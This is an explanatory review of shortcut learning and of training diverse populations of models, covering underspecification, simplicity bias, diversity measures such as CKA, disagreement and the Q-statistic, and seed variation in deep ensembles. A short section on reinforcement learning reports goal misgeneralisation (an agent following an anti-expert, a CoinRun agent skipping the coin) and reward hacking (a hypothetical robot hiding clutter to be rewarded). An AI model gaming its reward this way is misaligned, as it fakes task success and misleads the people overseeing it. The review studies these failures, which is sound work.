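# Training diverse populations of models to find and avoid hidden shortcuts

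## What a hidden shortcut is, and why a varied population might reveal it

Machine-learning models usually learn from examples. In supervised learning, the most common kind, people supply inputs with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match theirs. The model then follows some rule that works on those examples, but many other rules may work equally well. If a cue happens to accompany the correct answer, for instance, a model can get every example right by tracking only that cue. Researchers call such a cue, or the rule built on it, a shortcut. It works in training, but it isn't what the designers intended and it fails when conditions change.

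One proposed defence is to deliberately train a population of models that all fit the examples but differ from one another. At least one member might then use the intended cue, or disagreements between members might alert someone that more than one cue fits the examples. Two bodies of work pursue this idea. Disagreement training takes several neural networks, or several output layers ("heads") on one shared network, and trains them to agree on the labelled examples while giving different answers on other inputs. Quality-diversity search builds a collection of solutions that each perform well and behave differently, whereas ordinary optimisation keeps only the best one. It has proved useful in evolutionary robotics, and *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) names MAP-Elites as the representative quality-diversity algorithm.

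### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example of a hidden shortcut began as a thought experiment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagined a set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on them fails on cows at the beach because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used a stricter version, in which every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both score 100 per cent on these photographs. They disagree only when the usual pairing is broken, as in a photograph of a cow in a desert, which the first labels "cow" and the second "camel".

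The source data are the labelled photographs used for training. The target data come from the conditions in which people will use the model, and they usually have no labels. The intended solution is to go by the animal. Underspecification means that several different solutions, here two, fit the source data equally well.

A spurious correlation is complete when the shortcut agrees with the correct label on every training example. When there are exceptions, as in the 2019 version, the correlation is incomplete, though the shortcut still predicts nearly every label correctly. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measure this with a "spurious ratio", the proportion of a dataset on which the shortcut and the correct label agree. The mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio of the target data. If a tenth of the target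 photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, the mix rate is 10 per cent.

This problem occurs with real photographs of cows, at least anecdotally. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a three-picture illustration in which a commercial image tagger recognised a cow in an alpine pasture but missed cows on a beach. The paper also measures the effect of new surroundings, using images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Its classifier misidentified 19 per cent of animal images from camera sites used in training and 41 per cent from new sites. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these figures to 8 and 20 per cent. The error still more than doubled at new sites, so the wider scenery cannot account for the whole gap.

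### Why held-out data from the same source does not help

The usual safeguard against a misleading training score is to shuffle the labelled data, hold part of it back, and test the model on that part. This detects memorisation but not a shortcut, because shuffling gives both parts the same regularities. If every cow in the labelled data stands on grass, then every cow in the held-out part does too.

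Lee and colleagues consider the set of all models whose error on the source distribution is at most some small number ε. Two models can give different answers only where at least one is wrong, so any two models in the set differ on at most a fraction 2ε of source examples. If each errs on one photograph in a thousand, at most two in a thousand can be used to tell them apart, and collecting more photographs of the same kind does not change that proportion. When the spurious correlation is complete and both classifiers are perfect on source examples, the proportion is zero.

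A shortcut is easier to detect when the correlation behind it is incomplete. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. The background classifier then scores 95 per cent on held-out data but gets every cow on sand wrong. Anyone who has recorded the backgrounds can discover this by computing accuracy separately for each combination of animal and background. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. If the correlation is complete, the data contain no cows on sand, so accuracy for that group cannot be computed.

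Arjovsky and colleagues proposed another use for exceptions. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of the photographs from one country and 90 per cent of those from another. The link between cow and grass varies while the shape of a cow does not, so a training method can favour the stable cue, though this too works only if the shortcut's correlation varies between sources.

### Three studies from 2020

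*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a range of failures under the name "shortcut learning". One was a pneumonia detector that performed well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Of all possible decision rules, only some solve the training data, fewer also solve held-out data, and fewer still keep working when conditions change. Shortcuts are the rules that solve held-out data but fail when conditions change.

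A toy experiment showed how this happens. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location or the number of white pixels could each separate the classes. A simple fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. The two networks differ in inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, pretraining or optimiser makes one solution that fits the training data more likely than another.

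The inductive bias that matters most here is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive cue and ignore harder ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue as easier if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible with that cue alone. They stacked pairs of images, always matching a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Networks of four standard architectures learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among examples left their outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The difficulty of the photographs alone does not explain this, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

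In a synthetic dataset, networks preferred the easy cue even when it was right only 95 per cent of the time and the harder ones were always right. They scored about 95 per cent on test data. Researchers use constructed datasets like this because they can say what the cues are. The results show how strong the bias can be, but not how strong it usually is. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and shows theoretically that networks with one hidden layer have it.

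In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how much models differ when only chance varies in their training. Statisticians had long known that many models can fit the same data equally well, which Leo Breiman in 2001 called the Rashomon effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All 50 scored close to 75.9 per cent on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a model's score on the usual test was almost no use for predicting its score on the pixelated images.

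They found the same with a recognisable shortcut, associating professions with gender. One hundred versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, rated how similar two sentences were with about the same accuracy. But the correlation between their gender associations for professions and American employment statistics was 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others. The training data therefore did not force every version to rely on the shortcut to the same degree.

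Larger models have not removed the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. Their hardest benchmark tests whether models can identify a car's type when the background and a second object may both suggest the wrong answer. Parameter count correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary images but at only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on the cars. Two models that scored 83.0 and 83.1 per cent on ordinary images scored 31.2 and 86.4 per cent on their worst groups. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness better than model size did. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that generate text about images also often rely on backgrounds.

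### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

Shortcuts also arise in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and learns from a numerical reward instead of labels. There the shortcut can be a goal, as in goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, so the agent could earn just as much by following the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's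 view upside down, it got stuck. This doesn't count as goal misgeneralization, because the agent lost its competence. The best-known case of goal misgeneralization is an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent earns a high measured reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a formal version in which a stand-in reward is "hackable" if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward.

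Variety among top-scoring agents can help only if the intended behavior also earns a top score. In the world of spheres, the intended goal earned full reward during training, so a search among agents with full reward could in principle find one that pursues it. But if a robot earns more by hiding the mess than by tidying it, the honest robot is not among the top scorers, and a search among them will not find it, however varied they are.

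### The argument for a varied population

The case for the defence rests on five premises.

1. Several solutions fit the source data equally well, and the intended one is among them.
2. Standard training, which minimises a single model's average error on the source data, keeps arriving at the same solution when people repeat it independently, and that solution is often a shortcut.
3. A deliberate pressure towards diversity brings the intended solution into the population.
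4. Information that training did not contain can then pick out the intended solution, or the disagreement itself can serve as a warning.
5. The cost of training and examining the population is bearable.

Premise 1 holds by construction in the cows and camels example, but it does not always hold. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink may reflect something the doctor knew that the rest of the picture does not show, so a model that ignores the ink can score worse in training. In that case, as with the hacked reward, the intended solution fits the source data less well than the shortcut does.

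The evidence on premise 2 is mixed. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that networks trained independently and pooled into an ensemble still relied exclusively on the simplest cue, but the seed experiments showed real variation in what models rely on. These findings are compatible if chance changes how much a model relies on a cue more readily than which cue it relies on. Among the BERT versions, for example, the lowest correlation with employment statistics was still 0.3. So repeating the training may show that something is underspecified without producing a model free of the shortcut. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks that differ only by seed, have the same limitation.

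The argument depends most on premise 3. As Benoit and colleagues observe, selection cannot make up for a solution that the population lacks. Training for diversity rewards models for being different, but a model can differ from a background classifier in many ways without recognising animals. Success on constructed data may also not carry over to other tasks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that overcame simplicity bias on the stacked digits and photographs but was ineffective on harder tasks with more complex networks.

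Choosing among the members is called disambiguation. In the running example, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to do this, but the label has to come from outside the source data, and someone has to know which photograph to label. The work counted in premise 5 includes this human effort as well as the computing, which grows with every separate network in the population.

### Exposing a shortcut and avoiding one

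Premise 4 joins two claims that need different evidence. Avoiding a shortcut means ending up with a model that does not use it, while exposing one means learning that the source data left a choice open, and ideally what the choice was. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) proposes using its diverse models for both purposes. A user can select one model using a few labels from the target data, or keep them all to estimate uncertainty better.

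Avoiding a shortcut requires more than finding one, because the population must contain the intended solution, in a form accurate enough to use, and the selection must pick it out. *CoinRun* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary ensembles, which combine their models' answers, while diversification settles on one model. The relevant evidence is the chosen model's accuracy on target data and the number of labels used to choose it. Reporting the best model in the population, picked with hindsight, would not show whether the selection could have found it.

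A population can expose a shortcut even if all its classifiers are imperfect. A background classifier and another imperfect classifier may disagree about the cow in the desert, and a person who looks at the photograph will see why. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* by recreating an apocryphal story about a military tank detector. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and empty forests photographed on dark ones, and it separated the training images perfectly. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels. The two unlabelled images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that the original relied on brightness. This is a single demonstration by a company of its own technology, on a dataset built to contain one known shortcut, and the paper gives no technical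 details.

A fair test of whether varied populations expose hidden shortcuts would need many cases in which nobody knew the shortcut beforehand. It would have to count false alarms, because models also disagree over blurred or ambiguous pictures. It would also have to count missed shortcuts. If every model in a population has learned to rely on the background, they will all call a cow in the desert a camel, and their agreement will look just like that of models that have learned to recognize the animal.

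## How the diversity of models is measured

Training models to differ requires a measure of how different they are, and researchers have proposed dozens. Some measures compare the networks' weights or internal activity. Others compare the networks' sensitivity to parts of the input, their answers or their mistakes. Quality-diversity search mostly compares a few chosen features of behaviour, for example with a novelty score that increases with a solution's distance from earlier ones.

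Few of these measures come from research on shortcuts, so each needs to be checked against the running example. A useful measure should give a high value when one classifier relies on the animal and the other on the background, and a low value when both rely on the background, however much they differ in other ways.

### Weights

The most literal way to compare two networks is to measure the distance between their weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This distance can be large between networks that behave the same way and small between networks that behave differently. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. A layer of 20 neurons allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so two copies of the same background classifier can have weights that are far apart.

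Matching up the neurons first would remove that problem, but networks whose weights differ even after matching can still behave alike. BatchEnsemble builds ensemble members by making small modifications to one shared set of weights, to save compute and memory. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), these members have distinct weights but compute nearly the same function. Conversely, two classifiers can behave differently while sharing every weight except those of the last layer, as when one network has one head that classifies animals and another that classifies backgrounds.

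### Internal representations

A layer's representation of N photographs is a table with N rows and D columns that records the activity of the layer's D neurons on each photograph. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare two networks' representations of the same photographs. In its simplest form, CKA subtracts each neuron's average activity and then takes the inner product of every pair of rows. This gives an N-by-N table for each network, showing how similarly the network treats each pair of photographs. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two N-by-N tables, so it is 1 when they match up to scale and 0 when they are orthogonal.

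Reordering the neurons does not affect CKA, and neither does rotating or rescaling the whole representation. An older method, canonical correlation analysis, is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), the researchers who brought CKA to neural networks objected that this is too permissive. When a layer has more neurons than there are photographs, canonical correlation analysis treats almost any two representations as equivalent.

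Suppose one classifier uses the animal and the other uses the background, and each one's last hidden layer encodes only its prediction, +1 for cow and −1 for camel. If the spurious correlation in the source data is complete, the predictions always match there and CKA is 1. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the predictions are uncorrelated and CKA is 0. So even in this ideal case, CKA can tell the classifiers apart only with photographs that break the usual pairing.

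Layers in real networks encode much more than the final prediction. One layer may encode both the animal and the background, with the head determining which of them affects the output. Two models that share this layer but have different heads have identical representations there, with a CKA of 1, even if one uses the animal and the other uses the background. Conversely, two networks may give the same outputs from very different representations. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect measures on representations and measures on outputs to correlate.

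Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that tests 24 measures of model similarity, including CKA. They add artificial shortcut features to the training data. In one group of models the features always reveal the label, in another they are random, and in further groups they reveal it for a fixed share of examples. Each group has five models, and all of them process the same test set, in which the shortcuts are random. A measure does well if it rates models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups.

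This design works because the researchers control how much each group can rely on the shortcut. They point out that similarity between networks has no general ground truth. Someone who finds a CKA of 0.6 between two unfamiliar networks has no such groups for comparison, so they cannot tell whether the remaining difference concerns the background or something harmless.

### Input gradients and saliency maps

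An input gradient measures how much a model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. On a photograph of a cow in a pasture, the animal classifier should have large gradients on the cow, and the background classifier should have them on the grass. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is then close to zero. Unlike CKA, this comparison needs only ordinary source photographs.

Saliency maps such as Grad-CAM highlight the regions of an image that matter most to a prediction. Lee and colleagues suggest using them to choose between heads. A person could compare the highlighted region with the animal's position, or a program could do so if the dataset includes outlines of the objects.

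However, the location of the pixels a classifier uses is only a rough guide to the cue. If one classifier relies on the left side of the pasture and another on the right, their gradients do not overlap and the cosine is zero, but both will fail on a cow in the desert. Conversely, a classifier that uses the cow's shape and one that uses its colour may look similar because they draw on the same pixels. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to a photograph, and replacing a pasture with a desert is a large change.

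### Predictions, and where to compare them

Pairwise disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Computing it requires no labels or access to the models' internals, but the result depends on the choice of inputs.

Two classifiers can disagree on source data only where at least one is wrong, so two that are each 99 per cent accurate disagree on at most 2 per cent of it, whatever cues they use. With two classes and statistically independent errors, they disagree on 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98 per cent. Within the range of 0 to 2 per cent, the disagreement rate may depend only on how the classifiers label a few blurred pictures.

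Disagreement can vary much more on target data. If each classifier applies its own rule perfectly, the animal classifier and the background classifier disagree at a rate equal to the mix rate, and two background classifiers never disagree.

Agreement between models on familiar data is weak evidence that only one answer is reasonable. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight vision models from three architecture families and compared them with human annotators on CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The models were unanimous on 83.5 per cent of the test images and the annotators on 35.7 per cent. Some of this gap arises because about 50 people labelled each image, and one stray answer was enough to break unanimity. But the annotators' second choices followed sensible pairs, such as cat with dog and deer with horse,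 so carelessness does not explain the whole gap.

High disagreement on target data does not prove that two models use different cues either. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a two-class classifier and its exact opposite. If the original goes by the background, its opposite labels every grassy target photograph "camel" and every sandy one "cow". The two use the same cue but disagree on 100 per cent of the target data, far more than the animal and background classifiers would at most mix rates. The opposite classifier must still fit the source data to belong in the population, so it would need some sign that a photograph comes from the target set, which a change of camera might provide.

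Mutual information deals with this case. For two models' answers a and b, it is

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of answers. It measures how much one model's answer reveals about the other's. If cows and camels are equally common, two identical classifiers have a mutual information of 1 bit. So do a classifier and its opposite, since either answer fixes the other. The animal and background classifiers have a mutual information of 0 when all four combinations are equally common, which is why Lee and colleagues train their heads to make it small.

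Mutual information depends on the target data as well as on the models. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, the same animal and background classifiers have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so two classifiers that use entirely different cues score as if they partly relied on the same one.

Research on uncertainty also uses the name "mutual information" for a different quantity, which rises rather than falls as the members disagree more. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that this is the mutual information between a prediction and the choice of member. For an ensemble, one estimates it as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. With two members, it is 1 bit if one is certain of "cow" and the other of "camel", and 0 if both give the two labels even odds.

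### Errors

Work on ensembles has often compared mistakes instead of answers. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, collected ten measures of this kind. The pairwise ones start from four counts: a photographs that both classifiers get right, b that only one gets right, c that only the other gets right, and d that both get wrong. With n photographs in total:

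- disagreement is (b + c) / n;
- double fault is d / n;
- error correlation is (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)];
- the Q-statistic is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Kappa is the rate at which classifiers are right or wrong together, corrected for chance. The correction subtracts the rate expected from independent classifiers of the same accuracy, then divides the result by one minus that expected rate. Researchers have since used chance-corrected measures to compare language models' errors.

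The table works these out for three pairs of classifiers, each of which is right on 90 of 100 photographs.

| Overlap of errors | a, b, c, d | Disagreement | Double fault | Error correlation | Q | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten errors | 90, 0, 0, 10 | 0% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent errors | 81, 9, 9, 1 | 18% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No shared errors | 80, 10, 10, 0 | 20% | 0% | −0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |

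Double fault differs by only one photograph between the last two rows, but Q falls from 0 to −1. Accurate classifiers make few errors, so measures based on errors are calculated from small counts.

These measures can easily mislead on source data. If the animal and background classifiers both fail on the same ten blurred photographs, Q is 1 although they use different cues. Q can also be −1 for two background classifiers, which use the same cue, if they fail on different photographs. The measures work better on labelled target data, because background classifiers fail together on cows in the desert and the animal classifier does not. But anyone who has those labels can check directly which classifier gets the cows right. A background classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same cue but never make the same mistake, so Q and the error correlation are both −1, their value for maximum diversity.

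### The ambiguity decomposition

Ensemble researchers wanted diversity because it can make a combined prediction more accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much diversity helps when an ensemble averages its networks' numerical estimates.

Let y be the true value, v one member's estimate and V the average estimate. The member's error has two parts, v − y = (v − V) + (V − y), and squaring it gives

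(v − y)² = (v − V)² + 2(v − V)(V − y) + (V − y)².

Now average this over the members. The deviations v − V average to zero, so the middle term vanishes. Rearranging what is left gives

(V − y)² = average of (v − y)² − average of (v − V)².

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' mean squared error minus what Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, the mean squared distance of the members' estimates from their average. If the true value is 1 and two members estimate 0.6 and 1.2, the ensemble's estimate is their average, 0.9. The members' squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. Both estimates lie 0.3 from the average, so the ambiguity is 0.09. The ensemble's squared error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01.

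Since ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members. Estimating ambiguity requires no labels. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that networks in an ensemble should disagree as much as possible, as long as their individual errors do not grow.

This result is about averaging and does not carry over to shortcuts. For the cow in the desert, with 1 for cow and 0 for camel, the animal classifier outputs 1 and the background classifier outputs 0. Their mean squared error is 0.5 and their ambiguity is 0.25, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.25. That is better than the average member, but the animal classifier alone makes no error. A background classifier and its opposite also output 0 and 1, so they have the same ambiguity, though both rely on the background.

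If every member relies on the background, they all answer 0, so the ambiguity is 0 even though the squared error is 1. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that, in general, the networks in a strongly biased ensemble agree even outside the training set. High ambiguity on an input guarantees a high average error there, but the average error can also be high when the ambiguity is low.

Ambiguity can still help researchers choose which inputs to label. In one experiment, researchers trained five networks to learn a simple square wave, adding one example at a time. Picking the most ambiguous of 800 random inputs each time led to a lower error than picking at random. This method would not have found an input on which all five networks made the same mistake.

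### Other losses, and voting

The decomposition holds for squared error and a plain average, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to cross-entropy, the Poisson loss for counts, and a broad family of other losses. For each loss, the decomposition holds only if the ensemble combines its members' predictions in a particular way. For cross-entropy, this is a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

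Suppose the animal classifier gives the cow in the desert a 0.9 probability of being a cow and the background classifier gives it 0.1. The combined probability is 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the members' average loss is 1.20, the diversity term is 0.51 and the ensemble's loss is 0.69. The animal classifier alone has a loss of 0.11, so averaging again loses most of the benefit of the better model.

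Wood and colleagues write an ensemble's expected loss over possible training sets as unavoidable noise, plus the members' average bias, plus their average variance, minus diversity. Bias is the error of a member's typical prediction, and variance is how much its predictions change with the training set. More diversity lowers the loss only if the other terms stay fixed, which they seldom do. On handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units formed a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the larger networks did better because their bias and variance were lower. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against simply maximising diversity.

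For voting, where an answer is just right or wrong, they prove the stronger result that no measure of diversity that ignores the correct labels can give the difference between the ensemble's error and its members' average error, whatever rule combines the answers. An example from Kuncheva and Whitaker helps show why. Two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so a majority vote is always right. If one of the good classifiers becomes a copy of the bad one, the majority vote is always wrong. The votes split two to one in both ensembles, so an entropy measure of diversity takes its highest value for both.

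Kuncheva and Whitaker also tested how well their ten measures predict the benefit of voting. In a simulation, they generated right and wrong answers for teams of three, five or nine equally accurate classifiers, with diversity spread evenly over a wide range. The rank correlation between diversity and the vote's gain over the best single member had an absolute value between 0.94 and 0.99. They then listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 objects. In these teams, some pairs could be much more alike than others, and the correlations between diversity and the vote's accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

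The relationship was much weaker with real data. The researchers built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to diagnose breast tumours, giving each member a different subset of the same ten measurements. For majority voting, the correlations between diversity and the gain over the best member ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value. Experiments with teams of nine on two other datasets also found weak relationships on average. The gains in the tumour experiment were small, which makes them harder to predict, but Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the diversity measures might have little practical use in building ensembles.

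Double fault was a partial exception, with some strong correlations in the teams of nine. Shipp and Kuncheva likewise found that only double fault and a measure of how difficulty varies between inputs correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of some ways of combining classifiers. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

These experiments show that a measure can look excellent on constructed teams and be nearly useless on real ones, and most evidence about diversity and shortcuts also comes from constructed data. However, the experiments concern the accuracy of combined answers on test data that resemble the training data, where a shortcut would work too, so they do not directly test whether a measure can detect that a model uses a different cue.

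### Pairs that the numbers confuse

No single number is enough to show that two models use different cues. The table compares four pairs of classifiers. In the second pair, both classifiers have learned that grass means cow and sand means camel, but the target photographs show forest, snow, road and rock in equal shares. One classifier labels animals in forest or snow as cows, and the other labels animals in forest or on rock as cows. For the other pairs, all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the target data. The CKA values are based on the assumption that the last hidden layer encodes only the classifier's predicted label, except where two heads share a layer that encodes both cues.

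| Pair of classifiers | Cues | Disagreement | Mutual information | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | Different | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two background classifiers, new scenery | Same | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Background and its opposite | Same | 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| Animal and background heads on one network | Different | 50% | 0 bits | 1 |

The first two pairs have identical values on all three measures, although only the members of the first pair use different cues. A person might tell the pairs apart with saliency maps, by noticing that both members of the second pair respond to the scenery. An automatic comparison of the maps can also fail, for example when two classifiers both respond to the scenery but rely on different parts of a pasture.

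A more direct test changes one cue and leaves the rest of the picture alone. If the same cow is pasted onto grass and then onto sand, a classifier that relies on the background changes its answer, while one that relies on the animal does not. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues did this by shuffling the digits in their stacked images and leaving the photographs in place. This kind of test shows what a model relies on much more clearly than a similarity score does, but someone must first suspect a particular cue.

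## Why independently trained models tend to share the same shortcut

The easiest way to get a population of models is to train the same network several times, as in a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among the methods they survey for estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Premise 2 of the argument is that repeated training usually does not produce models that use different cues. If it did, there would be no need for a special pressure towards diversity.

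### Where a deep ensemble gets its variety

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they go through the training examples. They share the same data, architecture, loss and optimiser. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested such ensembles as fast substitutes for engineering simulations of airflow and car crashes. They warn that if the members converge on highly correlated solutions, the ensemble will show little uncertainty even when the shared prediction is wrong. The method does not compare new inputs with the training data, so the ensemble signals an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond to it differently.

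Simplicity bias persists despite this kind of randomness because learning an easy feature weakens the training signal for harder ones, an effect called gradient starvation. Suppose a network is learning to label photographs of cows and camels with the cross-entropy loss. For each photograph, let m be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The probability it gives to the wrong label is 1 / (1 + eᵐ), which is also the size of the correction that the photograph contributes to the scores. At the start, m is about 0 and the correction is 0.5. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so its contribution to m grows first. Once the background alone brings m to 5, the correction is 0.007, about a seventy-fifth of its initial size, which leaves little signal for learning the animal's shape.

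A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the photographs, but it doesn't make shapes easier to learn than grass. Consistent with this, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that pooling independently trained networks did not remove their reliance on the simplest cue. By the same reasoning, when two rules are about equally easy to learn, the seed could determine which one a network learns.

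### A case in which the seed mattered

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT, and only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied. On held-out sentence pairs like those used in training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two runs gave the same label 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

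The researchers then used HANS, a test set that targets three shortcuts. One of them, lexical overlap, is to assume that the first sentence implies any sentence made up only of its words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps like this one, the runs scored from 0 to 66 per cent. The table gives the accuracy on all the HANS examples for which each shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

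| Shortcut | What it assumes | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the first sentence's words follows from it | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the first sentence follows from it | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence follows from it | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Every run scored at least 93 per cent on the examples where lexical overlap gives the right answer, so the better runs did not do better simply by predicting less often that one sentence follows from another.

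*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap lie in a separate basin of the loss landscape from runs that failed. A basin is a region of weights that all fit the training data well, and moving between basins means passing through weights that fit it worse. The relatively successful runs used grammatical structure, while the others treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. In this case, the seed affected which kind of solution the network learned, not only how strongly it relied on one cue.

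This is real evidence against premise 2, but for only one of the three shortcuts. On the other two, none of the 100 runs was right even a quarter of the time. Even on lexical overlap, no run scored above 4 per cent when the first sentence was in the passive voice. A population built from these seeds would therefore have included models that partly avoided one shortcut, but none that avoided the other two.

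### Changing more than the seed

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the runs would vary more if each had its own pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a test of this using several copies of BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. On the HANS examples that break the shortcuts, pairs of fine-tuned models agreed 88.3 per cent of the time when they shared the same pretraining and 81.9 per cent when they didn't. Separate pretraining therefore raised disagreement by about half, but the models still agreed on more than four examples in five.

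In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made the comparison more systematic for image classifiers. They compared 82 models with a standard ResNet-50, mostly keeping to models with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they counted the test images that only one model got right, which is Kuncheva and Whitaker's disagreement measure. The count was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting weights. It was higher when they differed in training settings such as the learning rate, and rose further with differences in architecture, then training objective, then training data.

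The pairs whose errors overlapped less also made better ensembles. ResNet-50 scored 76.5 per cent alone and ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text, scored 75.5 per cent, but together they scored 83.4 per cent. Training on different data also gave the models different strengths. ResNet-50 was better at photographs of nature, while a version of CLIP, another model trained on images and text, was better at man-made things. Differences in architecture produced no such pattern.

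These figures come from test images that resemble ImageNet's training images, so they show that the models' errors differ, but not that the models avoid each other's shortcuts. A second dataset helps with a shortcut only if it lacks the coincidence that makes the shortcut work. If most photographs of cows on the web show grass, two collections gathered from the web will both reward a model for using grass to identify cows. The figures are still useful to anyone assembling a population without a special training method, because they show that changing the seed adds the least variety and changing the data adds the most.

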